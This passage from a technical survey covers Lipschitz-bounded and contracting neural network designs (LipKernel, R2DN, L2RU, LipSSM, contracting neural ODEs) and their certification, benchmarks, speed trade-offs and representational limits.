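4. Split F into [F₁ F₁₂; F₁₂ᵀ F₂], where F₁ belongs to x₁, and choose a diagonal Λ small enough that 2Λ⁻¹ − C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ is positive definite. Let R be the Cholesky factor of this matrix, and L that of F₂ − F₁₂ᵀF₁⁻¹F₁₂.
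5. Take U and V from the Cayley transform and compute the last kernel row from [C₂ D] = C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − RᵀVᵀL. The gain matrix for the next layer is G_out = ΛRᵀUᵀURΛ.

The bound holds even when the free kernel rows contain large values, because these values force Λ to be small, which shrinks G_out and so limits the weights of the next layer.

In step 4, LipKernel makes each diagonal entry of 2Λ⁻¹ larger than a weighted sum of the absolute values in the matching row of C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ. This condition guarantees positive definiteness but is stricter than necessary, so the formula excludes some valid multipliers.

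The other parts of an image network fit into the same chain:

- **Stride.** A convolution with stride 2 moves two pixels at a time. Grouping each 2-by-2 patch into one vector with four times as many channels turns it into an ordinary convolution that moves one patch at a time, although some entries of A₁₂ and B₁ may then have to be zero.
- **Average pooling.** If the pooling step has Lipschitz constant μ, the formula divides G_out by μ². For averages over separate 2-by-2 patches, μ = ½, so G_out becomes four times as large.
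- **Maximum pooling.** This step is nonlinear and handles each channel separately, so its inequality requires a diagonal G_out. LipKernel has a separate formula for this case.
- **Zero padding.** The inequality covers the complete output, including the part that extends beyond the image. Cropping the output can only reduce its energy.
- **The last layer.** After the convolutions, the network flattens the image into one vector, and its gain matrix contains one copy of G_out per pixel. The final layer has no activation and needs only G_in − WᵀW ⪰ 0. The choice W = VᵀL_in, where L_inᵀL_in = G_in, satisfies this.

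### Accuracy and speed

Pauli and colleagues compared the designs on images of handwritten digits, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels because the Fourier-based code requires side lengths that are a power of two. The network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, 4-by-4 kernels and stride 2, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. Each result is an average over three training runs.

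| γ | Layers | Observed bound | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attack ≤ 1 | Attack ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Ordinary | 221.7 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| 1 | Orthogonal | 0.960 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
| 1 | Sandwich | 0.914 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 0.952 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
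| 2 | Orthogonal | 1.744 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| 2 | Sandwich | 1.703 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 74.0% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 1.703 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 89.8% | 66.1% |
| 4 | Orthogonal | 2.894 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| 4 | Sandwich | 2.969 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 3.110 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 88.6% | 49.6% |

The sandwich network had the highest certified accuracy and did best under attack at every γ. LipKernel clearly beat the orthogonal network at γ = 1, but at γ = 4 it did worse under both attacks. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 61.9% to 59.6% when the attack grew from length 2 to 3. Its observed bound was above 200, so this probably means the attack had stalled, not that the network was robust.

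In a second network, with average pooling instead of the stride, LipKernel was 1.2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the almost-orthogonal layers of the previous section. Its certified accuracy at 108/255 was practically the same for γ = 1 and slightly lower for γ = 2 and γ = 4.

LipKernel's main advantage is speed after training. The program computes the kernel once and then runs an ordinary convolution. In tests with random weights on a laptop, a LipKernel layer took between less than 1 millisecond and about 100 milliseconds, depending on the number of channels and the image size. Sandwich and orthogonal layers took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds, which is two to three orders of magnitude slower. For a robot that processes camera images inside a feedback loop, this difference could determine whether the network is usable. However, the paper counts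 matrix inverses as part of the Fourier layers' work at run time. Storing these inverses after training, as described in the previous section, would narrow the gap, but the layers would still need Fourier transforms. LipKernel also needs inverses during training, along with Cholesky factors.

### The price of a fixed certificate structure

To keep the certificate small, these constructions use the same gain matrix at every pixel and leave out products of differences at separate pixels. The corresponding matrix in the sandwich layer is a convolution, so it can relate neighboring pixels. This may explain part of the sandwich network's lead.

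For images, P must also be block-diagonal. In one dimension, the inequality for the linear part of a layer is exact once the gain matrices are given, but in two dimensions it is only sufficient. The bound can also depend on which state-space model is used to represent the convolution. Pauli and colleagues cite experiments in which a model with more states than necessary gave a tighter bound.

The certificate also covers signals of any length, so its bound can be loose for finite signals such as real images. For the moving average above, the bound is 1 even if the input is a single sample. The output is then three samples, each one third of the input, so the true gain is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

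Results for two 18-layer residual networks trained on the handwritten digits suggest how much these restrictions can matter. In a residual layer, the input skips past the inner layers and is added to their output. Pauli and colleagues certified a bound of 13.64 for the fully connected network and observed 13.32. For the convolutional network, they certified 101.4 but observed only 15.3, although the product rule gave a much looser 343. Part of the gap between 101.4 and 15.3 may come from pooling or from a search that missed the worst inputs.

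### Residual layers and longer memory

LipKernel does not parameterize residual layers, but Pauli and colleagues derived an inequality for checking them. For w = u + W₂σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂ it is

[G_in−G_out −W₁ᵀΛ−G_outW₂; −ΛW₁−W₂ᵀG_out 2Λ−W₂ᵀG_outW₂] ⪰ 0.

If both gain matrices are I, the upper left block is zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must also have zeros in the rest of that block's rows and columns, so W₂ = −W₁ᵀΛ. This is the SLL layer of the previous section. Requiring each residual layer to be 1-Lipschitz under this test therefore determines W₂ from W₁ and Λ.

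Two later designs allow more than one inner layer. *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (2025) derives constraints for residual blocks with several such layers. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) writes a deep residual network as one block-tridiagonal matrix inequality and factors the matrix into LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular and the diagonal part D is positive definite. This bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network without requiring every layer to be 1-Lipschitz.

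*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) keeps LipKernel's chain of gain matrices but also trains A and B, so a layer's memory no longer has to end after a few steps. It shows that, given suitable gain matrices and multipliers, the layer inequality holds exactly when a rescaled version of [A B; C D] has spectral norm at most 1. A variant of the Cayley transform produces such matrices from free parameters.

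## 2023–2026: Faster recurrent models, state-space models and neural ODEs

A REN is slow on a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast only when it can do many operations at once. Within each time step, an acyclic REN computes its neurons one after another, and it must finish each time step before starting the next. Newer designs remove one of these two sequential loops. Other models replace the fixed time step with a differential equation.

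### R2DN: a network in place of the equilibrium layer

Barbara, Wang and Manchester's robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) differs from a REN in two places. Barbara and colleagues set D₁₁ = 0, which removes the equilibrium layer, and replace the activation σ with a whole feedforward network φ:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + bₓ, vₜ = C₁xₜ + D₁₂uₜ + b_v, wₜ = φ(vₜ).

The output equation stays the same. The network φ must be 1-Lipschitz for every value of its parameters. The experiments use sandwich layers, but convolutional, residual and transformer-like networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 would also work.

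Stability follows from the small-gain condition. Compare two runs with the same input, and suppose that some P ≻ 0 gives the linear part the property

V(Δxₜ₊₁) − V(Δxₜ) < |Δwₜ|² − |Δvₜ|², where V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx,

whenever Δxₜ and Δwₜ are not both zero. The linear part then has a Lipschitz bound below 1 from w to v. Since φ is 1-Lipschitz, |Δwₜ| ≤ |Δvₜ|, so the right side is never positive and V shrinks at every step.

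To build such a linear part, take free matrices X, Y, C₁ and G₁ and compute

H = XᵀX + εI + [C₁ᵀC₁ 0; 0 G₁G₁ᵀ],

E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ), A = E⁻¹H₂₁, B₁ = E⁻¹G₁.

This is the parameterization of stable linear systems from the first section with an extra term in H. Larger values of C₁ and G₁ increase E and so shrink A and B₁. With one state, X = [1 1; 0 1] and C₁ = G₁ = 1, and ignoring ε, E is 2.5 and A = B₁ = 0.4. If φ has slope s, a step multiplies the gap between two runs by 0.4 + 0.4s, which lies between 0 and 0.8. Raising C₁ and G₁ to 10 increases E to 101.5, and the factor stays between −0.975 and 0.995.

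The small-gain condition can be far too strict for a given loop, as it was for the saturating actuator in the first section. Barbara and colleagues respond that training adjusts both halves of the loop. A linear part G and a network φ may violate the condition even when there are invertible matrices M and N for which MGN⁻¹ has a bound below 1 and Nφ(M⁻¹v) is 1-Lipschitz. In that case, an R2DN can learn the rescaled parts directly, and they form the same loop as G and φ.

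Rescaling does not always help. Consider a model with one state and one ReLU neuron, where A = 0.5, C₁ = 1 and B₁ = −1.4. Each step multiplies the gap between two trajectories by a factor between −0.9 and 0.5, so the model is contracting, yet its linear part has a gain of 1.4/(1 − 0.5) = 2.8. Any rescaling that lowers this gain raises the neuron's Lipschitz constant by the same factor. An R2DN can still represent the model, because σ(v) = ½v + ½|v|. Moving the first term into the linear part gives A = −0.2 and B₁ = −0.7, with |v| as the new nonlinearity. The gain is now 0.7/(1 − 0.2) = 0.875, and |v| is 1-Lipschitz. The free choice of φ therefore removes much of the conservatism, although the certificate still needs one constant P, as for a REN.

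Prescribing a Lipschitz bound γ from u to y is harder. The condition then couples D₁₂, D₂₁ and D₂₂ while D₁₁ must remain zero, and Barbara and colleagues parameterize only the case D₂₂ = 0. In that case, keeping the spectral norms of D₁₂ and D₂₁ below √γ is enough, and the Cayley transform does this. The input can still affect the output within the same time step through φ. They expect the restriction to limit what the model can represent when γ is small, but they have not measured the effect because all their experiments use contracting models without a prescribed γ.

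### What the change gains in speed

The experiments, run on a GPU, compare R2DNs with acyclic RENs of similar parameter count. The tasks include the F-16 data, the reaction–diffusion observer and a feedback controller for a linear system. In the two image tasks, the model reads a picture one pixel at a time and classifies it after the last pixel.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
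| F-16 identification, per time step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| Observer, per time step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control, per time step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

Training was also much faster, except for the observer, where the speedup was smaller because the training loss needs only one-step predictions. R2DNs did slightly worse than RENs on the F-16 data and CIFAR-10, better as observers, and about equally well on the other tasks. GPUs run the REN's neuron-by-neuron loop especially inefficiently, so the speedup could be smaller on a small robot's processor.

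R2DNs also need fewer parameters per neuron. An equilibrium layer with k neurons has about k² parameters, while a feedforward network with k neurons spread over L layers has about k²/L. For the same number of parameters, the R2DN can therefore have √L times as many neurons. Barbara and colleagues fitted models of increasing size to one nonlinear function and measured expressivity as the inverse of the test error. The time needed to compute gradients rose with this measure at a fitted slope of 0.47 for RENs and 0.085 for R2DNs.

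The linear part scales less well because X has 4n² entries for n states. Barbara and colleagues suggest replacing XᵀX with a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one, or using many small linear systems in parallel, but they have not tested either idea.

### Parallel scans

An R2DN still works through a sequence one time step at a time. A linear recurrence does not have to. Two consecutive steps of hₜ₊₁ = ahₜ + bₜ combine into

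hₜ₊₂ = a²hₜ + (abₜ + bₜ₊₁),

which has the same form as a single step. A GPU can therefore merge all neighboring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 steps, this takes ten rounds of merging, plus a similar number to fill in the states in between. Programmers call the procedure a parallel scan. With n states and a diagonal matrix A, each merge takes only a few multiplications per state. A dense A requires products of full n-by-n matrices, which can cancel the advantage.

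Deep state-space models exploit this. They keep all their memory in linear systems and place the nonlinear functions between those systems, where they act on every time step separately. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, built such a model with a prescribed ℓ2 gain. An input matrix W_in is followed by r layers and an output matrix W_out:

y⁽⁰⁾ = W_in u, y⁽ⁱ⁾ = y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + φᵢ(gᵢ(y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)), y = W_out y⁽ʳ⁾.

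Each gᵢ is a linear system hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Bdₜ, zₜ = Chₜ + Ddₜ that starts from h₀ = 0. Each φᵢ is a memoryless function, such as a sandwich network, with Lipschitz bound ζᵢ and φᵢ(0) = 0.

### The bounded-real inequality

A linear system has ℓ2 gain at most γ if some P ≻ 0 satisfies

[AᵀPA−P+CᵀC AᵀPB+CᵀD; BᵀPA+DᵀC BᵀPB+DᵀD−γ²I] ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means that the negative of the matrix is positive definite. Evaluating the quadratic form at (hₜ, dₜ), with V(h) = hᵀPh, gives

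V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ) + |zₜ|² − γ²|dₜ|² ≤ 0.

Summing this over time from h₀ = 0 gives ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖d‖. Control engineers call the condition the bounded-real inequality. It is exact for linear systems, because a suitable P exists whenever A is stable and the gain is below γ.

By Schur complements, and after rescaling P, the condition becomes

[W Y; Y* Z] ≻ 0, with W = [P PA; A*P P], Y = [PB 0; 0 C*], Z = [γI D*; D γI].

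The star marks the conjugate transpose, because the entries may be complex. Massai and colleagues satisfy it with a diagonal A in four steps:

1. Set each eigenvalue to λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i exp(θ)), where μ and θ are free real numbers, and put the eigenvalues on the diagonal of A.
2. Set P = A*A + εI. Since every |λ| is below 1, W is positive definite.
3. Take a free matrix D̃ and set D = γD̃/(‖D̃‖ + ε), where the bars denote the spectral norm. The norm of D is then below γ, so Z is positive definite.
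4. Take a free matrix Ỹ with the same zero blocks as Y, and divide it by 1 + ‖W^(−1/2)ỸZ^(−1/2)‖ to get Y. Its two nonzero blocks determine B and C.

Each eigenvalue has magnitude exp(−exp(μ)), which lies between 0 and 1 for every real μ. At μ = −4.6 the magnitude is 0.99, so 37% of a state's value remains after 100 steps, while at μ = 0 only one step reduces it to 37%. The state also rotates by exp(θ) radians per step, which lets the model oscillate.

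This parameterization is direct but not complete, because it ties P to A and scales B and C together by a single factor. Step 3 restricts it further, since the norm of D is close to γ unless D̃ is about as small as ε. When the norm is close to γ, the direct path uses nearly all of the allowed gain and leaves little for B and C.

Massai and Ferrari-Trecate's first version, from 2025, is complete, except for a set of measure zero, for systems with equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs. But its matrix A is dense, so the computer has to compute the time steps one after another. *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagonal version for robot controllers, which a later section covers.

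### Combining the layers, and what the gain leaves out

A layer adds its input to the output of its nonlinear branch, so its gain is at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ. To give the whole model a bound γ̂, Massai and colleagues rescale the output matrix:

W_out = γ̂W̃ / (‖W̃‖ · ‖W_in‖ · ∏(1 + γᵢζᵢ)), with W̃ a free matrix.

The designer chooses only γ̂, while training adjusts every γᵢ and ζᵢ and the formula compensates. If three layers each have γᵢζᵢ = 1, their combined bound is 8, even if the branches partly cancel the inputs they are added to. This combined bound is therefore as loose as the one from the product rule in the first section.

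Unlike a Lipschitz bound, an ℓ2 gain does not protect a model that is already handling a large signal when a small error arrives.

The L2RU model, as defined above, has both an ℓ2 gain bound and a Lipschitz bound. A linear system's gain is also its Lipschitz constant, and each φᵢ has Lipschitz bound ζᵢ, so the same product is a Lipschitz bound for the whole model. Massai and colleagues state only the ℓ2 gain bound. The Lipschitz bound is stronger and depends on the choice of φᵢ. For example, a standard gated linear unit computes y = u₁s(u₂), where s is the logistic function. Its gain is at most 1 because s never exceeds 1. But at u₂ = 0, its slope with respect to u₂ is u₁/4, so at u₁ = 400 a change of 0.01 in u₂ moves the output by about 1. Massai and colleagues used gated linear units in their nonlinear benchmark. If these were standard units, that model would have an ℓ2 gain bound but no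 Lipschitz bound.

### Accuracy against speed

The first experiment tests the linear part alone. The team trained the complete and diagonal versions to match a linear system with eight inputs, eight outputs and a gain of 3, using bounds from 1 to 12. The complete version had a much lower error at every bound. When the bound γ was 3, its learned gain stayed slightly below 3 because the formula becomes numerically delicate near the limit, but it recovered the true gain under somewhat looser bounds. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even when the bound was much larger.

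In timing tests on sequences of 32 to 2,048 steps, the scan's speed advantage grew with sequence length, but its overhead cancelled the benefit on short sequences. The scan also helped less when the team increased the number of states at a fixed length.

The complete model was also more accurate on Cascaded Tanks, a standard benchmark in which water flows through two tanks that can overflow. With about 1,360 parameters, it reached a test error of 0.316 and trained in 83 seconds. The diagonal model, with 1,385 parameters, reached an error of 0.430 and trained in 13 seconds. Over four runs, the standard deviations were 0.054 and 0.140, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in speed. The errors would have ranked about 6th and 16th among the benchmark's published entries at the time. Training also set the overall gain here, so the results don't measure the accuracy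 lost by fixing it in advance.

Learning long memory depends heavily on initialization. The team fitted linear systems whose slowest responses faded over about 10 to 200 steps. Starting with eigenvalues close to the unit circle helped both versions, especially the complete one, which otherwise tended to learn a response that faded too fast.

### A tighter bound without the scan

LipSSM, introduced in the previous section, avoids multiplying layer bounds together by passing gain matrices from layer to layer. Yoshino and colleagues searched for inputs and weights that bring the model as close as possible to its certified bound of 1, and reached at least 0.996 in every trial with up to eight layers. Because the search also changed the weights, it shows that the design can nearly reach its bound, but not that the bound is tight for a network trained for another purpose.

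They also fitted the system xₜ = αxₜ₋₁ + uₜ, yₜ = tanh(xₜ) with a prescribed bound of 10. LipSSM used two states per layer, and LipKernel used kernels of length 3, 7 or 11. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the output's power, and the computation time per run.

| α | Best LipKernel error | LipSSM error | LipKernel time | LipSSM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.0005 | 0.43 ms | 5.8 ms |
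| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.0006 | 0.46 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 0.0031 | 0.43 ms | 5.0 ms |

LipSSM has a dense matrix A and took about 100 minutes to train, compared with 10 for LipKernel. LipKernel's limited memory explains only part of its error. At α = 0.1, an input three steps old has a weight of only 0.001 in the state, so even the shortest kernel covers almost all the inputs that matter. In that case, LipKernel's certificate or training must have caused most of the error.

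### Scans for nonlinear models

A nonlinear recurrence has no simple merging rule, but a computer can solve it by repeated linearization. It starts from a guess for the whole trajectory, linearizes the model around that guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan, and uses the solution as the next guess. This saves time only if it converges within a few rounds.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show that stability determines whether a nonlinear recurrent model can be evaluated efficiently in parallel across time steps. In a chaotic model, a trajectory can satisfy the recurrence almost perfectly at every step and still be far from the true one, because a tiny error at the start grows. They measure this with the smallest singular value of the linearized problem. If gaps between runs shrink by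 10% per step without overshoot, this value is at least 0.1 for sequences of any length, but if gaps grow by 10% per step, it falls below 10⁻⁴¹ after 1,000 steps. For contracting models, the total time grows at most like (log T)² with the sequence length T, given enough parallel processors. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) interprets a contracting nonlinear model as a stack of roughly log T linear state-space layers.

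RENs and R2DNs are contracting for every parameter value, so the result also applies to them. For these models the scan would have to combine dense matrices, which limits the benefit when there are many states.

### RENs in continuous time

A neural ODE is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. A numerical solver can compute its state at any moment, which suits measurements taken at irregular times. In *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Martinelli and colleagues turn the acyclic REN into such a model by replacing xₜ₊₁ with the derivative:

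dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + bₓ, v = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b_v, w = σ(v).

The model is contracting if some P ≻ 0 and some positive diagonal Λ satisfy

[−AᵀP−PA −C₁ᵀΛ−PB₁; −ΛC₁−B₁ᵀP 2Λ−ΛD₁₁−D₁₁ᵀΛ] ≻ 0.

The quadratic form of this matrix at (Δx, Δw) equals −dV/dt − 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw. The form is positive, and the slope inequality makes (Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw non-negative, so V must decrease. If the matrix stays positive definite after 2ωP is subtracted from its upper left block, gaps shrink at least as fast as e^(−ωt), up to a constant factor.

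The discrete-time inequality contains the quadratic term [A B₁]ᵀP[A B₁], which has no counterpart here, so the weights are easier to recover. Let H = XᵀX + εI with blocks for the n states and q neurons, and let P = X_PᵀX_P + εI. With free matrices U and Y, set

A = −½P⁻¹(H₁₁ + Y − Yᵀ), B₁ = −P⁻¹(H₁₂ + U), C₁ = Λ⁻¹Uᵀ.

Λ and D₁₁ come from H₂₂ exactly as in an acyclic REN. A larger version of the inequality handles a general incremental IQC.

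The missing quadratic term also permits very strong feedback. For example, a model with one state and one ReLU neuron can have A = −1, B₁ = −100, C₁ = 100 and D₁₁ = 0. With P = Λ = 1, the test matrix is [2 0; 0 2], so the model passes easily. While the neuron is active, the gap between two runs shrinks at a rate of 10,001.

### What a solver can do to the guarantee

The certificate applies to the exact solution of the differential equation, which a computer only approximates. The simplest solver, explicit Euler, replaces x with x + h·dx/dt for a small time step h. In the example above, each step multiplies the gap between the two runs by 1 − 10,001h while the neuron is active. At h = 0.001 this factor is about −9, so the simulated runs separate although the exact ones converge. For the simulated runs to converge as well, h would have to be below about 0.0002.

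Implicit Euler evaluates the derivative at the end of the step instead. The factor becomes 1/(1 + 10,001h), which is below 1 for every step size. More generally, implicit Euler preserves contraction in a constant metric. But each step requires solving an equation for the new state, much as an equilibrium layer does.

Runge–Kutta methods, which include both Euler methods, differ in the same way. According to *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023), a simple algebraic test on a method's coefficients determines whether it prevents gaps from growing whenever the exact flow does. Some explicit methods do so only with an added limit on how fast the dynamics can be. Adaptive solvers shorten their steps when the estimated error is too large. This usually prevents the kind of divergence in the example, but a small estimated error does not prove contraction.

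Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that a solver may destroy the guarantee, and they leave solvers that preserve incremental IQCs to future work. The problem is more serious for controllers because, as Zakwan and colleagues point out, discretizing a continuous-time controller can invalidate its ℓ2 gain and with it the stability proof for the loop. Special discretizations keep the gain but again lead to an implicit equation, which is one reason Zakwan and colleagues design their controllers in discrete time.

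Martinelli and colleagues tested their model on a simulated damped pendulum, using noisy measurements taken at random times during the first three seconds of 200 swings. In simulations longer than three seconds, an unconstrained version could become unstable, while runs of the contracting version kept getting closer together. Ten training sets with different sampling times gave test losses between 0.00037 and 0.0091. The paper calls these losses similar, but they differ by a factor of 25, so the sampling times mattered.

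Some differential equations can be designed so that solutions never move apart, even when computed with explicit Euler. If f(x) = −cx + g(x) and g has Lipschitz bound c, the distance between two exact solutions never grows. The same is true of an Euler step with h ≤ 1/c, because x + hf(x) = (1 − hc)x + hg(x) has a Lipschitz bound of at most 1. This argument holds for any norm. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) similarly reduces the design of such equations to the design of Lipschitz-bounded maps. It measures the distance between two states by the sum or the maximum of the absolute differences between their entries. Requiring stability in these norms excludes some stable systems, even linear ones with two states. The experiments are small, with a toy flow and a model of opinions in a network of four people.

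### Extended linearization

The continuous-time REN uses one constant metric P. Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, drop this restriction for systems without an input. Any smooth f with a rest point x* can be written as f(x) = A(x)(x − x*), where A(x) is the average of f's derivative along the line from x* to x. They call this form an extended linearization, and they learn A(x) directly:

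A(x) = −P_s(x)ᵀP_s(x) + P_a(x) − P_a(x)ᵀ − αI, with α > 0.

The matrices P_s(x) and P_a(x) are the outputs of unconstrained neural networks. The skew-symmetric part cancels in the derivative of the squared distance to the rest point:

d/dt |x − x*|² = 2(x − x*)ᵀA(x)(x − x*) ≤ −2α|x − x*|².

Every trajectory therefore approaches x* at least as fast as e^(−αt), for all values of the parameters.

Two trajectories need not approach each other from the start. Jaffe and colleagues use a theorem by Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad to show that the system is contracting in some metric that varies with the state. The theorem provides a metric only on each bounded, closed region, although Jaffe and colleagues describe the guarantee as global.

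A system whose matrix A(x) has the required form can converge to x* without being contracting in the sense of the first section. One example is the system in the plane with x* = 0 and A(x) = [−1 −r²; r² −1], where r is the distance from the origin. Its trajectories spiral inwards, and those further out rotate faster. Two trajectories that start close together on the same ray at r = 10 first move apart until the gap is about 38 times its initial size. At r = 100 the factor is about 3,800, and no single overshoot β covers the whole plane.

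The formula also cannot represent some contracting systems. The linear system with matrix [−1 4; 0 −1] is stable, but its trajectories can move away from the origin before they return, violating the bound on |x − x*|. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 turns the matrix into [−1 1; 0 −1], which the formula can represent. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also learn an invertible change of coordinates. They train it jointly with the dynamics because coordinates learned separately may not make the data contracting.

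They compared the model with three others on handwritten curves, simulated pendulums with up to eight links and a difficult optimization flow. Theirs had the lowest average error on all eight datasets. On the two-dimensional handwriting, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the next best model, but on the largest pendulum the difference was small, at 0.44 compared with 0.45. The error measures how far apart the curves are and ignores timing. The models started from the initial points of the training curves, so the test measures how well they reproduce demonstrations, not how accurately they predict new ones.

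## What contracting models cannot represent

Two runs of a contracting model with the same input approach each other exponentially, so in the long run the state depends only on the input. This makes the models of the previous sections predictable on unfamiliar data, but it also prevents them from reproducing a system that keeps a permanent record of its past.

### One input, one long-run response

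Hold the input constant and let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be any trajectory. Starting from x₁ instead gives x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which is another trajectory under the same input, because neither the input nor the equations change over time. Contraction limits the gap between the two:

|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| ≤ β αᵗ |x₁ − x₀|.

The steps shrink geometrically, so the trajectory converges to a point. If the equations are continuous, that point is a rest point, and contraction makes every other trajectory converge to it too.

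If the input repeats every T steps, the gap between xₜ₊T and xₜ also shrinks to zero, so every trajectory settles into the same response with period T. In *State-space fading memory*, Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) prove a continuous-time version that assumes only that states are bounded and that the influence of past inputs fades, not necessarily at an exponential rate.

Contracting models therefore cannot represent several familiar kinds of behavior. A bistable switch has two stable rest points under the same input. A self-sustained oscillator keeps moving under constant input. In a chaotic system, neighboring trajectories separate. An exact integrator, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, preserves any difference between two initial states forever. A counter that tracks whether the number of pulses is odd or even alternates between two states when a pulse arrives at every step, which is a constant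 input.

The effects of past inputs fade in the same way as those of initial states. If two input sequences differ only at time 0, the two runs differ only in their state from time 1 on. With a rate of 0.99 and an overshoot of 1, that difference shrinks to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 of its initial size, after 1,000 steps. At a slower rate of 0.9999, about 90% remains after 1,000 steps, and a leaky integrator that adds up 1,000 ones reaches 952. A contracting model can therefore imitate an integrator quite well over a limited time.

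A contracting state can store information permanently in its sign. For example, the rule xₜ₊₁ = ±0.99xₜ, with a minus sign whenever the input is 1, tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. But the state shrinks toward zero, so any small disturbance eventually outweighs it, and reading the sign requires an output that jumps at zero. Revay and colleagues prove that every REN that passes their contraction test has a finite Lipschitz bound, which rules out such an output.

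### What the certificate and a small γ exclude

Even a contracting system with only one state can lack a constant metric P. Consider

dx/dt = −x(1.5 + sin x).

The factor 1.5 + sin x lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so every solution decays to zero. The gap between two neighboring solutions stays proportional to their speed and never exceeds 5e^(−0.5t) times its initial size, so the system is contracting with an overshoot of 5. Near x = π, however, the right side of the equation has a slope of about 1.64, so neighboring solutions that start there first move apart. With one state, every constant metric is a multiple of ordinary distance, so none can certify contraction. Dividing small distances by 1.5 + sin x gives a metric that can.

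Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine (2008), in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics*, point out that a system converges exponentially from every initial state if and only if it has a contraction metric, provided the metric may vary with the state. For a jet-engine model, their computer search found no metric with constant or quadratic entries, although this does not prove that none exists. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2026) identifies, for a class of polynomial systems, planes in the state space on which no constant metric certifies a positive contraction rate. A metric that varies with the state adds a term for its own change along the trajectory, which can help outside those planes.

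Diagonal multipliers also exclude some weights that give contracting models, because the test treats the neurons' slopes as independent. For example, it rejects xₜ₊₁ = 0.9σ(xₜ) − 0.9σ(−xₜ), where σ is the ReLU, even though this simplifies to xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ, which a REN can represent with a single linear term.

A small prescribed Lipschitz bound γ also limits how strongly the output can respond to changes in the input. The leaky integrator xₜ₊₁ = 0.99xₜ + uₜ with output y = x is contracting, but its Lipschitz constant is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. To meet a bound of γ = 10, the designer has to divide the output by ten or shorten the memory by lowering the coefficient from 0.99 to 0.9. Tighter bounds also gave larger errors on the F-16 data.

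### Systems with fading memory

Contracting models can approximate systems with fading memory. Bainier and colleagues express this property with a memory kernel w, a function that falls from at most 1 towards 0. For equal initial states, the outputs at time t may differ by no more than an increasing function of

the largest value of w(t − s)·|u(s) − u′(s)| over all earlier times s.

A bistable switch fails this test, and no contracting model can approximate it closely. Suppose one early push leaves the switch at 1 and another leaves it at 0. After a long stretch of identical input, a contracting model with a continuous output produces almost the same value in both cases, so its error is about one half or more in at least one of them.

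Boyd and Chua proved the main positive result in 1985. Under mild assumptions, a stable linear system followed by a static nonlinear function can approximate any time-invariant system with fading memory as closely as desired. Bainier and colleagues extend this to state-space models. Their theorem assumes that the effect of different initial states dies out, that a bounded difference in inputs causes only a bounded difference in states, and that the inputs share common limits on their size and rate of change. For discrete time, *Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) shows that echo state networks with a linear output map can approximate every fading-memory system over infinite time if the inputs are uniformly bounded. The REN theorem by Wang and colleagues also assumes bounded inputs.

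These theorems allow the memory to fade at any speed, but a contracting model's memory fades exponentially. Many time series have a power-law memory instead. For example, at j = 1,000, j^(−1.5) is about 0.00003 and 0.99^j is about 0.00004. At j = 2,000, the power law is still about 0.00001, while the exponential has dropped to about 0.000000002.

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, measures what this mismatch costs in forecasting. If each state update shrinks gaps by a factor ρ, the linear influence of the j-th most recent input is at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). Suppose the best forecast weights past inputs by c·j^(−p), with p > 1. A squared error of at most τ then requires

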